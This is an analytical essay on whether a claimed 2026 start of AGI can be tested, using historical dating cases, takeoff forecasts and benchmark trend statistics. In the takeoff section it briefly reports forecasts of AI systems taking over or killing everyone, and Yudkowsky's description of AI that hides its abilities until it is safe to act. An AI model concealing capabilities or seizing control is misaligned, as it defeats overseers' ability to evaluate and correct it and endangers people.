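A claim that AGI has begun can be refuted even though the boundary of AGI is blurred. A photograph of a man with thick hair refutes the claim that he is bald, although nobody knows how many hairs a bald man may have. The claim that AGI began in 2012 fails in the same way. A speaker can, however, protect a claim from refutation by refusing to say which definitions of AGI count.

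A gradual change can happen even if nobody can say when it began. People grow old, for example, though nobody can name the day they became old. So it is a mistake to argue, as some people do, that AGI cannot have begun if nobody can say when it did. Altman's remark that one cannot draw a clear line between no AGI and AGI is compatible with AGI having begun, with it not having begun, and with the present being a borderline case. The lack of a line counts only against exact dates. If Astra is a borderline case, "AGI began on 3 September 2026" is not true as the word is now used, though people could make it true by adopting a convention. They have adopted such conventions for other gradual changes, with mixed success.

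### How economists date recessions

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation, first published dates for US expansions and recessions in 1929. A committee of economists has chosen the dates since 1978. The committee defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, though a very deep decline can partly make up for being short. It dates the start of a recession to the month when activity peaked. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee looks mainly at six monthly series, including employment, income and industrial production, but has no fixed rule for weighting them.

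In *The business cycle dating process*, Robert Hall, who chaired the NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee for 46 years, describes the basic problem that different indicators turn at different times. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* gives the indicators' peaks for the recession that accompanied the financial crisis.

| Indicator | Peak, as estimated in late 2008 |
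|---|---|
| National output, measured by income | Third quarter of 2007 |
| Employment, from a survey of households | November 2007 |
| Employment, from a survey of employers | December 2007 |
| Personal income, excluding government transfers | December 2007 |
| Industrial production | January 2008 |
| National output, measured by products (GDP) | Second quarter of 2008 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | June 2008 |

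These indicators work much like the definitions of AGI in the example. On their own, they only narrow the start of the recession to an interval of almost a year. The committee chose December 2007, partly because it regards the employers' survey as the most reliable measure of employment. Its choice did not depend on GDP, the best-known statistic. The Belfer Center points out that when the committee declared the recession, official GDP for the first two quarters of 2008 was still above its level at the end of 2007.

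The NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee declared the peak twelve months after it occurred. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) still listed March 2001 as the latest peak. It explained that the committee waits until activity has fallen so far that the decline would count as a recession even if recovery began at once. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* adds that any upturn after such an announcement would count as a new expansion. By waiting, the committee can make a claim that no longer depends on later events, though better data could still correct it.

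How long the NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee waits to announce a change depends on how abrupt the change is. It dated the start of the pandemic recession to February 2020 and announced it four months later, on 8 June. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) explains that the fall in employment and production was so large and widespread that it would count as a recession even if it proved brief. For the six recessions since 1980, the committee announced the start after about seven months on average and the end after about fifteen. The date also depends on the unit of time. Before the pandemic recession, monthly economic activity peaked in February 2020, but quarterly activity peaked in the last quarter of 2019.

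A popular alternative is to call a recession after two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. In 2022 the US government reported two such quarters, and some commentators announced a recession. The committee did not, because jobs and industrial production were still growing. Two years later the government revised its annualised figure for the second quarter from a fall of 0.6 per cent to growth of 0.3 per cent (Axios, 2024). Frankel (2024), in *BEA revision confirms no recession in 2022*, says this vindicated the committee. He was a member in 2008, so he is not a neutral judge, but the episode shows that a mechanical rule based on one variable can produce a false alarm.

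The committee has not changed any date it has announced since 1978, but this does not show that each date is correct, because no official body publishes other dates to compare them with. The NBER's dates gained their authority through use. The Commerce Department began printing them in 1961 without endorsing them, and the government never compiled its own.

### The Anthropocene

Geologists rejected the Anthropocene, a proposed epoch of human influence on the Earth, even though they had an exact marker for its start. A working group set up in 2009 looked for a signal that would appear in sediments worldwide at the same time. It chose the rise in plutonium from nuclear weapons tests, and its reference site was Crawford Lake in Canada, where mud settles in visible yearly layers.

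At first the researchers had too little mud from each year to measure its plutonium separately, so they combined several layers. In 2023 they proposed 1950 as the start, mainly because radiocarbon dating already counts years from 1950. New cores then allowed them to test single layers. McCarthy, Patterson and colleagues (2025) report in *High-resolution analysis of the varved succession at Crawford lake across the base* that the main rise in plutonium came between the 1951 and 1952 layers, and that the earlier chronology was off by a year. This fits the first hydrogen bomb test, on 1 November 1952. The group proposed a boundary within the 1952 layer.

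In early 2024 the responsible subcommission voted down the proposal by twelve votes to four, with two abstentions, Smithsonian Magazine reported. Renato de Almeida, a geologist at the University of São Paulo, told the earth-science magazine Eos that the issue was what the plutonium marker signalled; the date it appeared was not in dispute. Some eighty years is almost nothing on the scale of an epoch, and the animals and plants of the present epoch are still here. Almeida also noted that geologists cannot know what changes will follow, which is close to Danto's point about narrative sentences.

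Other critics objected to any single date. The Breakthrough Institute's *Moving On from the Anthropocene* lists earlier candidates, including the exchange of species between continents after 1492, the start of farming about 11,700 years ago and the use of fire hundreds of thousands of years ago. Philip Gibbard, a member of the subcommission, and several colleagues argue in *The Anthropocene as an event, not an epoch* that human impacts began at different times in different places, and that an ongoing "event" describes them better than an epoch with a precise start.

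Martin Head, a vice-chair of the subcommission, told Eos that the vote broke its statutes and that the working group had not been allowed to revise its proposal. The parent body, the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS, 2024), upheld the result. But its statement also called "Anthropocene" an "invaluable descriptor" and expected scientists and the public to keep using it, so a term can stay useful without an official start date.

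Astra's launch and its score on ARC-AGI-3 also have exact dates. Someone who proposes either as the start of AGI still has to show that it marks a change large enough to deserve the name.

### The Industrial Revolution and oxygen

Historians often place the start of Britain's Industrial Revolution around 1760, but the term became standard in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884. Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian quoted in *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?*, wrote that scholars once saw the Industrial Revolution as a dramatic "take-off" but now generally accept that labour productivity growth accelerated gradually.

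The date also depends on what one measures. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, find that English productivity did not grow before 1600 and began growing then, long before the famous machines of the Industrial Revolution. Growth later accelerated, but their estimate of when has changed between versions of the paper. A Marginal Revolution blog post, also titled *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), quotes the March 2021 version, and a Cambridge web page carries another early version.

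| Version of the paper | Slower growth, per decade | Faster growth, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 4%, 1600–1810 | After 1810 |
| Another early version | 3%, 1600–1760 | 6%, 1770–1860 |
| Latest version | 2%, 1600–1800 | 5%, 1810–1860 |

The same three economists, studying the same country, moved their date for the acceleration in productivity growth by about half a century between versions of their paper, but kept 1600 as the start. Even at the faster rate in the latest version, productivity would take about 140 years to double. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in output to the declining importance of land in production, rather than to faster productivity growth. Nobody concludes from this that the Industrial Revolution did not happen, but a historian who gives a start date has to say whether it is for inventions, output or productivity.

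A discovery can lack an exact date even when the thing discovered is definite. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn asked when chemists discovered oxygen. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 by heating red oxide of mercury, but took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided that it was ordinary air with less phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier at first thought the gas was pure air, but by 1777 he recognised it as a distinct gas and a main component of the atmosphere. He still believed that oxygen contained a "principle of acidity", an idea that chemists abandoned only decades later.

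Kuhn argued that discovering something involves recognising both that it exists and what it is, which usually takes time. If collecting oxygen in a jar counts as discovering it, others did so before Priestley, but if discovery requires a correct understanding of the gas, Lavoisier had not yet discovered it either. Kuhn could still give an interval with fairly firm ends, because he held that nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774 and that chemists had done so by 1777 or shortly afterwards.

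Like Priestley, an AI company could misidentify what it has. It could have an AGI on its servers and take it for something less, or take a lesser system for AGI. A modern chemist could identify the gas in Priestley's jar by testing it, but researchers testing an archived copy of Astra would first have to agree on what they were testing for.

### What an agreed date requires

Of these cases, only recessions have start dates that nearly everyone accepts. Precision doesn't explain the difference, since the NBER weights its indicators by judgement and the Anthropocene group had a more exact marker.

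| Case | Agreed variable | Rule | Waiting period | Body with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US recessions | Employment, income and output | A deep, broad and lasting decline | 4 to 12 months for a start | The NBER's committee |
| Anthropocene | Plutonium, but not as the sign of an epoch | The first major rise | About 70 years, too short for many geologists | The IUGS, which said no |
| Industrial Revolution | None | None | Over a century before the name caught on | None |
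| Discovery of oxygen | None | None | None | None |

The choice of variable seems to matter most when dating the start of a gradual change. The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS) had authority and a clear proposed rule, but many geologists did not accept that a rise in plutonium marked a new epoch. People also disagree about which variable would mark the start of AGI, and the companies that declare it do so on or near the day of a launch, without a waiting period.

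The NBER has taken 8 to 21 months to confirm that an expansion has begun. With the same delay after September 2026, a verdict on Astra would come between May 2027 and June 2028. Brockman imagined people looking back from a slightly later date. Waiting would help only if the judges had first agreed which changes to look for and how large they must be.

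## What forecasts of gradual or sudden progress imply for the claim

If AGI began with Astra, how much should have changed by 2028 depends on how AI progresses from here. If AGI quickly leads to far more powerful systems, people will soon be able to tell whether it has arrived, but if AI improves gradually, they may still disagree in 2028 about when it began. Forecasters call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level *takeoff*, and they have argued for years about whether it will be gradual or sudden.

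### Speed, acceleration and jumps

"Gradual" and "sudden" can refer to three properties of progress. Speed is how much a measure rises in a given time, and acceleration is an increase in that speed. A jump, or discontinuity, takes a measure far above its earlier trend in one step. The research group AI Impacts studied historical technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which includes cases with different combinations of these properties. The jumps below are measured in years of progress at the earlier rate.

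| Technology | Lasting change in the rate of progress | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | No sharp change | None of ten years or more |
| Book production in Western Europe | Doubling time fell from 104 to 43 years after the printing press | None that stands out from a noisy record |
| The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship | None; some forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship | About 400 years |
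| Superconductors, 1987 | Record temperature began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41 | 140 years |

Progress can also be very fast without any jump. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. The article discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 per cent in about three years, an average of more than two percentage points a month. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

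### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that takeoff would count as gradual if world output doubled over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3 per cent annual growth, while doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to transform the economy before anyone built the most powerful ones. His "slow" takeoff therefore has larger early effects than a sudden one.

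AI Impacts applied a general version of this test to estimates of past world output. It looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier over a period four times as long. The only cases were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. This gives Christiano's forecast some support, though estimates of prehistoric output are very rough.

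The test has a weakness that *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. AI has little effect on total output until it makes up a large part of the economy, so output can surge even if AI has developed steadily. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at 100 while AI output, $a$, multiplies by $g$ each year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when

$$100 + ga = 2(100 + a), \quad \text{so} \quad a = \frac{100}{g-2}$$

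The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the growth of leading AI companies' revenue at about 4.1-fold a year. If AI output kept growing at that rate, the one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI output reached about 48. Four years earlier, AI output would have been below 0.2, so total output would have risen from about 100 to 148, short of doubling. Christiano's test would classify this takeoff as sudden, even though AI output had grown by the same factor every year. In this simple model, a takeoff passes the test only if AI output grows less than about threefold a year. Revenue is an imperfect measure of output, and earlier technology industries did not sustain such growth, but failing the test would not prove that AI output had jumped.

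Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects sudden change. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he argued that a system can contain nearly all of its successor's technology and have almost none of its effects. For example, chimpanzee brains are very similar to human brains, but chimpanzees have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. He mainly expected world output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until a superintelligent AI abruptly killed everyone. On that forecast, world output would not double within any four-year period before then.

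Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers work directly on making AI useful, so its usefulness should improve more steadily. This is a good reason to doubt the analogy, but it doesn't exclude a threshold beyond which AI becomes much more useful. Yudkowsky accepts that some measure will always look continuous in retrospect. A smooth curve of test scores would not refute his forecast, which is about effects on the world.

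Christiano believes progress will be gradual, but he does not expect a long wait. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he predicted very rapid progress very soon and said that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months.

### Scenario models

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a fast takeoff driven by AI that automates AI research. In it, a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence arrive within months of each other in 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A detailed story is less likely to come true in full than a vague one, so a wrong detail does not refute the general forecast.

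In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a new model with several milestones. An Automated Coder can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher makes the project's human researchers obsolete. The next general milestone is AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, which exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

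How quickly the later milestones follow depends on whether AI improves faster and faster once it does the research itself. Suppose the first doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes one year, and each further doubling takes $b$ times as long as the one before. The time needed for $n$ doublings, in years, is

$$T_n = \frac{1-b^n}{1-b}$$

The model behind *AI 2027* used a $b$ of about 0.7. Five doublings would then take 2.8 years, and no number of doublings would take more than about three years and four months, though in reality some limit would stop the process before then. In the December model's median case, $b$ was about 1.2 if only the AI's research judgement improved, so five doublings would take 7.4 years. Neither curve contains a jump, but the first leads to an explosion and the second slows down. The forecasters were unsure which to expect, as doublings became faster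 in 38 per cent of their simulations.

The group has revised its forecasts several times:

| Date | Forecast or revision |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lifland gives even odds of an Automated Coder by mid-2032. He gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within a year, and 60% within three years |
| Early 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moves his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
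| August 2026 | The group estimates that progress is running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027* |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |

Kokotajlo's earlier revision comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The project's August revision also lowered the probability it gave to very fast takeoffs, because the model now included the time needed to train new systems. The November forecast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), followed an estimate by METR that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research and that this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario.

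It is reasonable to revise forecasts often as evidence comes in, but the size of these changes shows how uncertain the dates are. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing one of the December model's 33 parameters could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The milestones are more useful than the dates for evaluating AGI claims because the milestones specify what to look for.

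### "Gentle singularity" and "foothills"

Some AI executives use the word "singularity", which Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* defines as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. In a 2025 essay, Sam Altman predicted a "gentle singularity", in which huge changes come bit by bit and people get used to each one. In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has said people are "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

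Hassabis's foothills metaphor implies that most of the climb is still ahead, so it is compatible with AGI not yet existing, but Altman's later remark implies that the singularity has begun. Neither man attached a growth rate or a deadline to his phrase, so it is hard to say what would refute either one. For Altman's forecast, one could ask whether ordinary institutions keep up with each advance, and for Hassabis's, whether progress over the next few years is much greater than over the last few. Neither question has a clear answer until someone chooses a measure.

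### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early a result arrived. If a measure rose from $y_0$ to $y_1$ over $t$ years, and had previously risen by $r$ a year, the discontinuity is

$$D = \frac{y_1-y_0}{r} - t$$

In the group's example, a measure was 600 five years ago and rising by 2 a year, and a new invention has now taken it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential trends, the same method applies to the logarithm of the measure.

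AI Impacts investigated 38 trends for discontinuities. It called a discontinuity "large" if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and "robust" if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

| | Count |
|---|---|
| Trends with a discontinuity of at least 10 years | 20 of 38 |
| Trends with a discontinuity of at least 100 years | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with a large, robust discontinuity | 12 of 38 |
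| Events that caused a large, robust discontinuity | 10 |

Nuclear weapons caused one of the clearest sudden jumps in technological progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that earlier explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the strength of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

On average, each trend had about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, so someone who followed twenty trends would expect to see one about every fifty years. This rate is a reason for initial doubt when a company says that its new model is a century ahead of the trend. It doesn't give the probability that AGI has begun, because AI could reach AGI through steady progress, and a model could jump on one measure without being AGI.

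The figure of 12 trends in 38, or 32 per cent, is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It describes the result as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a separate collection of 50 technologies and found big discontinuities in 12. Its author guessed that a third of those would count as large and robust, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, and thought that even this might be too high.

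The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researcher expected. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this. Likewise, someone who expects AI progress to accelerate will find a smaller jump in the same result than someone who expects steady progress.

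Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the measure. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 caused a jump in the speed of short messages equal to about 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate. But it transmitted words so slowly that a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for other measures. A score on one AI benchmark is more like a single feature than like overall usefulness, so a jump in that score should be less surprising.

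AI may differ from earlier technologies. The investigation covered only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either. Two cases are too few to settle the question, and the programs in both trends played no part in designing their successors. Measuring discontinuities in years of progress is also awkward for a fast-moving field. If a measure doubles every year, a ten-year discontinuity is a 1,024-fold improvement on top of the trend. A fourfold improvement would equal only two years of progress and would not count, even if it turned a tool into a replacement for a worker.

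Steady progress can cause a jump. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots managed it in 1919, they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Anyone who had followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted this. In the same way, Christiano could be right that AI will improve gradually, and Yudkowsky could still be right that its effects will be sudden. For example, AI agents could become steadily more reliable until a company no longer needed a person to check their work, and employment could then change suddenly.

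Jumps may also help predict later progress. Progress changed speed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a real jump in 2026 would make unusually fast progress in 2027 more likely, and a lack of such progress would be a reason to doubt that the jump was important.

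### What the start of AGI would look like

Each forecast implies something different about a claim that AGI began in September 2026. The deadlines in the last column are examples, since the forecasters did not set any for this claim.

| Forecast | What the start would look like | When people could recognise it | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's gradual takeoff | Useful systems spread and economic growth rises | After several years | No lasting rise in world growth by 2032 |
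| Yudkowsky's sharp break | One system crosses a threshold, with drastic effects | Within days or months, if anyone survives | Life is still ordinary a year later |
| AI Futures Project | AI replaces coders and then researchers at AI companies | Within months at the companies, later outside | The companies still need human researchers at the end of 2028 |
| Altman's gentle singularity | A series of advances, each of which soon seems normal | Only in retrospect | Progress stalls for years |
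| Hassabis's foothills | Research speeds up while AGI is still ahead | When AGI arrives | Progress levels off before AGI |

If takeoff is sudden, strong evidence should soon confirm a true claim that AGI has begun. By December 2026, three months after its launch, Astra had not caused the kind of break that Yudkowsky describes. This is good evidence that Astra is not the system he had in mind. It is weaker evidence against Brockman's or Huang's claims, since they could mean a system that matches people at most cognitive work without transforming the world at once. But if they mean that, their claims don't imply the sudden transformation that forecasts like Yudkowsky's have led people to associate with "AGI".

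Large effects might also take time to appear. Axios notes that even if an intelligence explosion happened rapidly inside AI companies, daily life could take far longer to change, because firms have to reorganise their work and people have to decide when to trust the systems. Yudkowsky has described AI that hides its abilities until it is safe for it to act. A supporter of the claim can appeal to such delays, but should state in advance how long they could last.

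A failed forecast does not necessarily refute the claim. If world output doubled within one year without an earlier four-year doubling, Christiano's forecast would be wrong, but AGI might well have begun in 2026. If human researchers were still essential in 2028, the AI Futures Project's forecast would be wrong, but a system that met the ten-ability definition might still exist.

Gradual progress, which Brockman describes as AGI coming in bits and pieces, makes his claim easier to defend but less informative. Suppose that AGI begins at some point in a ten-year period, or 120 months. If a sudden event marks the start, only one month is correct, and a month picked at random has a 1 in 120 chance of being right. If the change is gradual and any month in a five-year interval is defensible, the chance is 1 in 2. A listener would then learn little more from "AGI began in September 2026" than that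 the date lies somewhere in the interval.

### The same test result under two forecasts

A benchmark jump should change someone's belief in the claim by an amount that depends on which forecast they accept. Let $C$ be the claim that AGI has begun, by a definition fixed in advance, and let $E$ be a new model's sudden leap on a test of unfamiliar tasks. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

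The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the leap if AGI has begun divided by its probability if AGI has not begun. Suppose two people both start with a 20 per cent belief that AGI has begun, or odds of 1 to 4. One expects gradual progress and thinks that scores on single benchmarks often leap, with or without AGI. The other expects sudden progress and thinks that such leaps are rare until a system crosses the AGI threshold. A year then passes without large effects on the world. All their starting probabilities are invented.

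| | Gradual forecast | Sudden forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of the leap if AGI has begun | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of the leap if it has not | 40% | 10% |
| **Belief after the leap** | **27%** | **69%** |
| Chance of a year without large effects if AGI has begun | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of such a year if it has not | 95% | 95% |
| **Belief after that year** | **26%** | **19%** |

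The leap multiplies the odds that AGI has begun by 1.5 for the person who expects gradual progress and by 9 for the one who expects sudden progress. The uneventful year hardly changes the first person's odds but lowers the second person's to slightly below where they started. The calculation treats the two observations as independent, given whether AGI has begun.

Most people are unsure which forecast is right, and the observations are also evidence about that. Someone who starts by giving each forecast an even chance should therefore adjust those chances as well, rather than average the two columns. In this example, the leap raises that person's probability of AGI to 43 per cent and lowers their probability for the sudden forecast from 50 to 37 per cent, because that forecast made a leap less likely overall. After the uneventful year, they give AGI a probability of 25 per cent and the sudden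 forecast 19 per cent.

The result depends most on the assumption about how often a benchmark score leaps without AGI. The historical record suggests that scores on narrow measures jump fairly often, which is a reason to doubt the 10 per cent in the sudden column. If the figure were 45 per cent, the leap would raise the second person's belief to 33 per cent instead of 69. Someone who cites Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that AGI has begun therefore needs to estimate how often scores leap like that on other tests.

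## Measuring whether progress has jumped

Astra's leap on ARC-AGI-3 could reflect a wider jump in AI ability or an improvement largely specific to that test. Telling the two apart requires a measure that covers many benchmarks over several years. According to Epoch AI, single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one scale.

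### How the index works

Schools face a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. If enough pupils have sat both exams, a statistician can use item response theory to work out which was harder and place everyone on one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, traces the AI version to Ho and colleagues' paper "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks". This version can compare models even if each has taken only some of the tests.

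The index assumes that every model $m$ has one underlying ability $C_m$, which nobody can observe directly. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score is then

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. If the benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 160 would score 88 per cent and one at 170 would score 98 per cent. The second 10-point gain in ability adds less to the score than the first, so the index can keep rising after a benchmark has saturated. Epoch AI builds the index by looking for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores.

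The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores also shift slightly as new results come in. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the data of 1 September 2026 and 162 when Lee published Astra's score shortly afterwards.

### Testing for acceleration

In April 2026 the group asked whether progress had sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the test, which used four measures:

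| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Length of tasks, mostly in software | Yes |
| Maths index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Code written in at most five attempts, without outside tools | No |

For each measure, the researchers tried eight curves: a single straight line, a separate line for each of two kinds of model, a line that could bend once, and five curves that steepened continuously. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date and so represents a "singularity".

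Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted data that had not been used to fit them. A curve's good fit to past data is weak evidence that it is right, because a flexible curve can always be made to fit well. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones, then repeated this, adding one model to the fitted data each time. It judged the curves mainly by the average size of their errors over the following six months. It also checked whether leaving out any single model would change which curve ranked first.

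Across the three measures that showed acceleration, two separate lines fit the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models started above the line for ordinary models and then improved two to three times as fast, so progress both jumped and stayed faster afterward.

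Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up but weaker evidence about the shape of the change. The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the break in the ECI in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and found a smaller break in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

Progress on WeirdML, the exception, may have stayed on one trend line because developers had not focused on the restrictive conditions it tests. There was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change in the trend. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to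 check. This seriously limits how well the three measures can support a claim about *general* intelligence.

### Where Astra falls on the trend

Epoch AI updated the trend with data from 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's launch. Since September 2024 the best score had risen by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6.4 points a year on the earlier trend line. The group calculated a 90 per cent prediction interval for the score of the next model to take the lead. If the trend continues, that model should have a one in twenty chance of scoring above the interval.

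For 3 September 2026, the trend gives 165.3 and the upper end of the interval is 170.8. The gap of 5.5 points equals 4.7 months of progress at the current rate, so a model has to be about five months ahead of its time to stand out. In general, a model's lead in months is

$$\text{lead} = 12 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{trend on the release date}}{\text{trend's rise per year}}$$

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend at release | Upper end of interval | Lead |
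|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, against the earlier line | Sept 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 137.7 | 7.6 months |
| o1, against the earlier line | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 139.2 | 15.7 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, against the later line | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 164.8 | 1.3 months |
| Claude Fable 5, against the later line | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 166.9 | Under 2 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, against the later line | Sept 2026 | 166 | 165.3 | 170.8 | Under 3 weeks |

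Astra took first place on the index, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, with almost exactly the score the trend predicted for the next leader. Its score would have to be re-estimated by nearly five points to fall outside the interval. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index in Hong's comparison, but a model released in mid-November would have needed a score of about 174 to stand out.

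By contrast, o1 was clearly outside the interval. Its 16-month lead is far short of AI Impacts' ten-year standard, but it marked a real change in direction. That change would have been easier to miss in September 2024, because o1-mini's score was inside the interval and the line used to calculate the interval was fitted partly to models that came later.

One model above the interval would not prove much, and a run of high scores would be more convincing. About seven models a year have taken the lead since September 2024. If each has a 5 per cent chance of landing above the interval by luck, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one will in a given year.

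### Why ARC-AGI-3 leapt and the index did not

On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra. On the ECI, the same two models are four points apart. The two results are compatible if a small gain in ability greatly raises the ARC-AGI-3 score.

Putting the two pairs of numbers into the logistic formula gives ARC-AGI-3 a slope of about 0.75 and a difficulty of about 165. The next table uses that curve to show how the score would change if the index rose steadily. The table is an illustration based on two models, not an estimate by Epoch AI.

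| ECI | When the trend reaches it | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | April 2026 | 2% |
| 162 | June 2026 | 8% |
| 164 | Start of August 2026 | 27% |
| 166 | September 2026 | 63% |
| 168 | November 2026 | 88% |
| 170 | January 2027 | 97% |

On a benchmark this steep, a score can go from near zero to near the maximum in nine months while general ability rises in a straight line. The curve also gives about 0.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43 per cent. It is much less accurate for Claude Opus 5, giving about 6 per cent when the model scored 30.2 per cent. Ability at these games evidently depends on more than the general ability the index measures.

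This is another reason to think that such leaps are fairly common without AGI, and that Astra's leap should therefore raise belief in AGI only modestly.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* describes a similar result on another combined scale. GPT-6 Astra made large gains on a coding index but performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index. The bigger rise on the Intelligence Index came in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than September's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Someone who dated AGI by the largest rise on that index would choose GPT-6.2 Astra over GPT-6 Astra, the model Brockman named.

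### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown roughly exponentially. METR first estimated that it doubled every seven months, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. With a revised set of tasks, METR found that the horizon doubled about every four months for models since 2024, or a factor of eight a year. For models from 2025 alone, the estimated doubling time was about three months.

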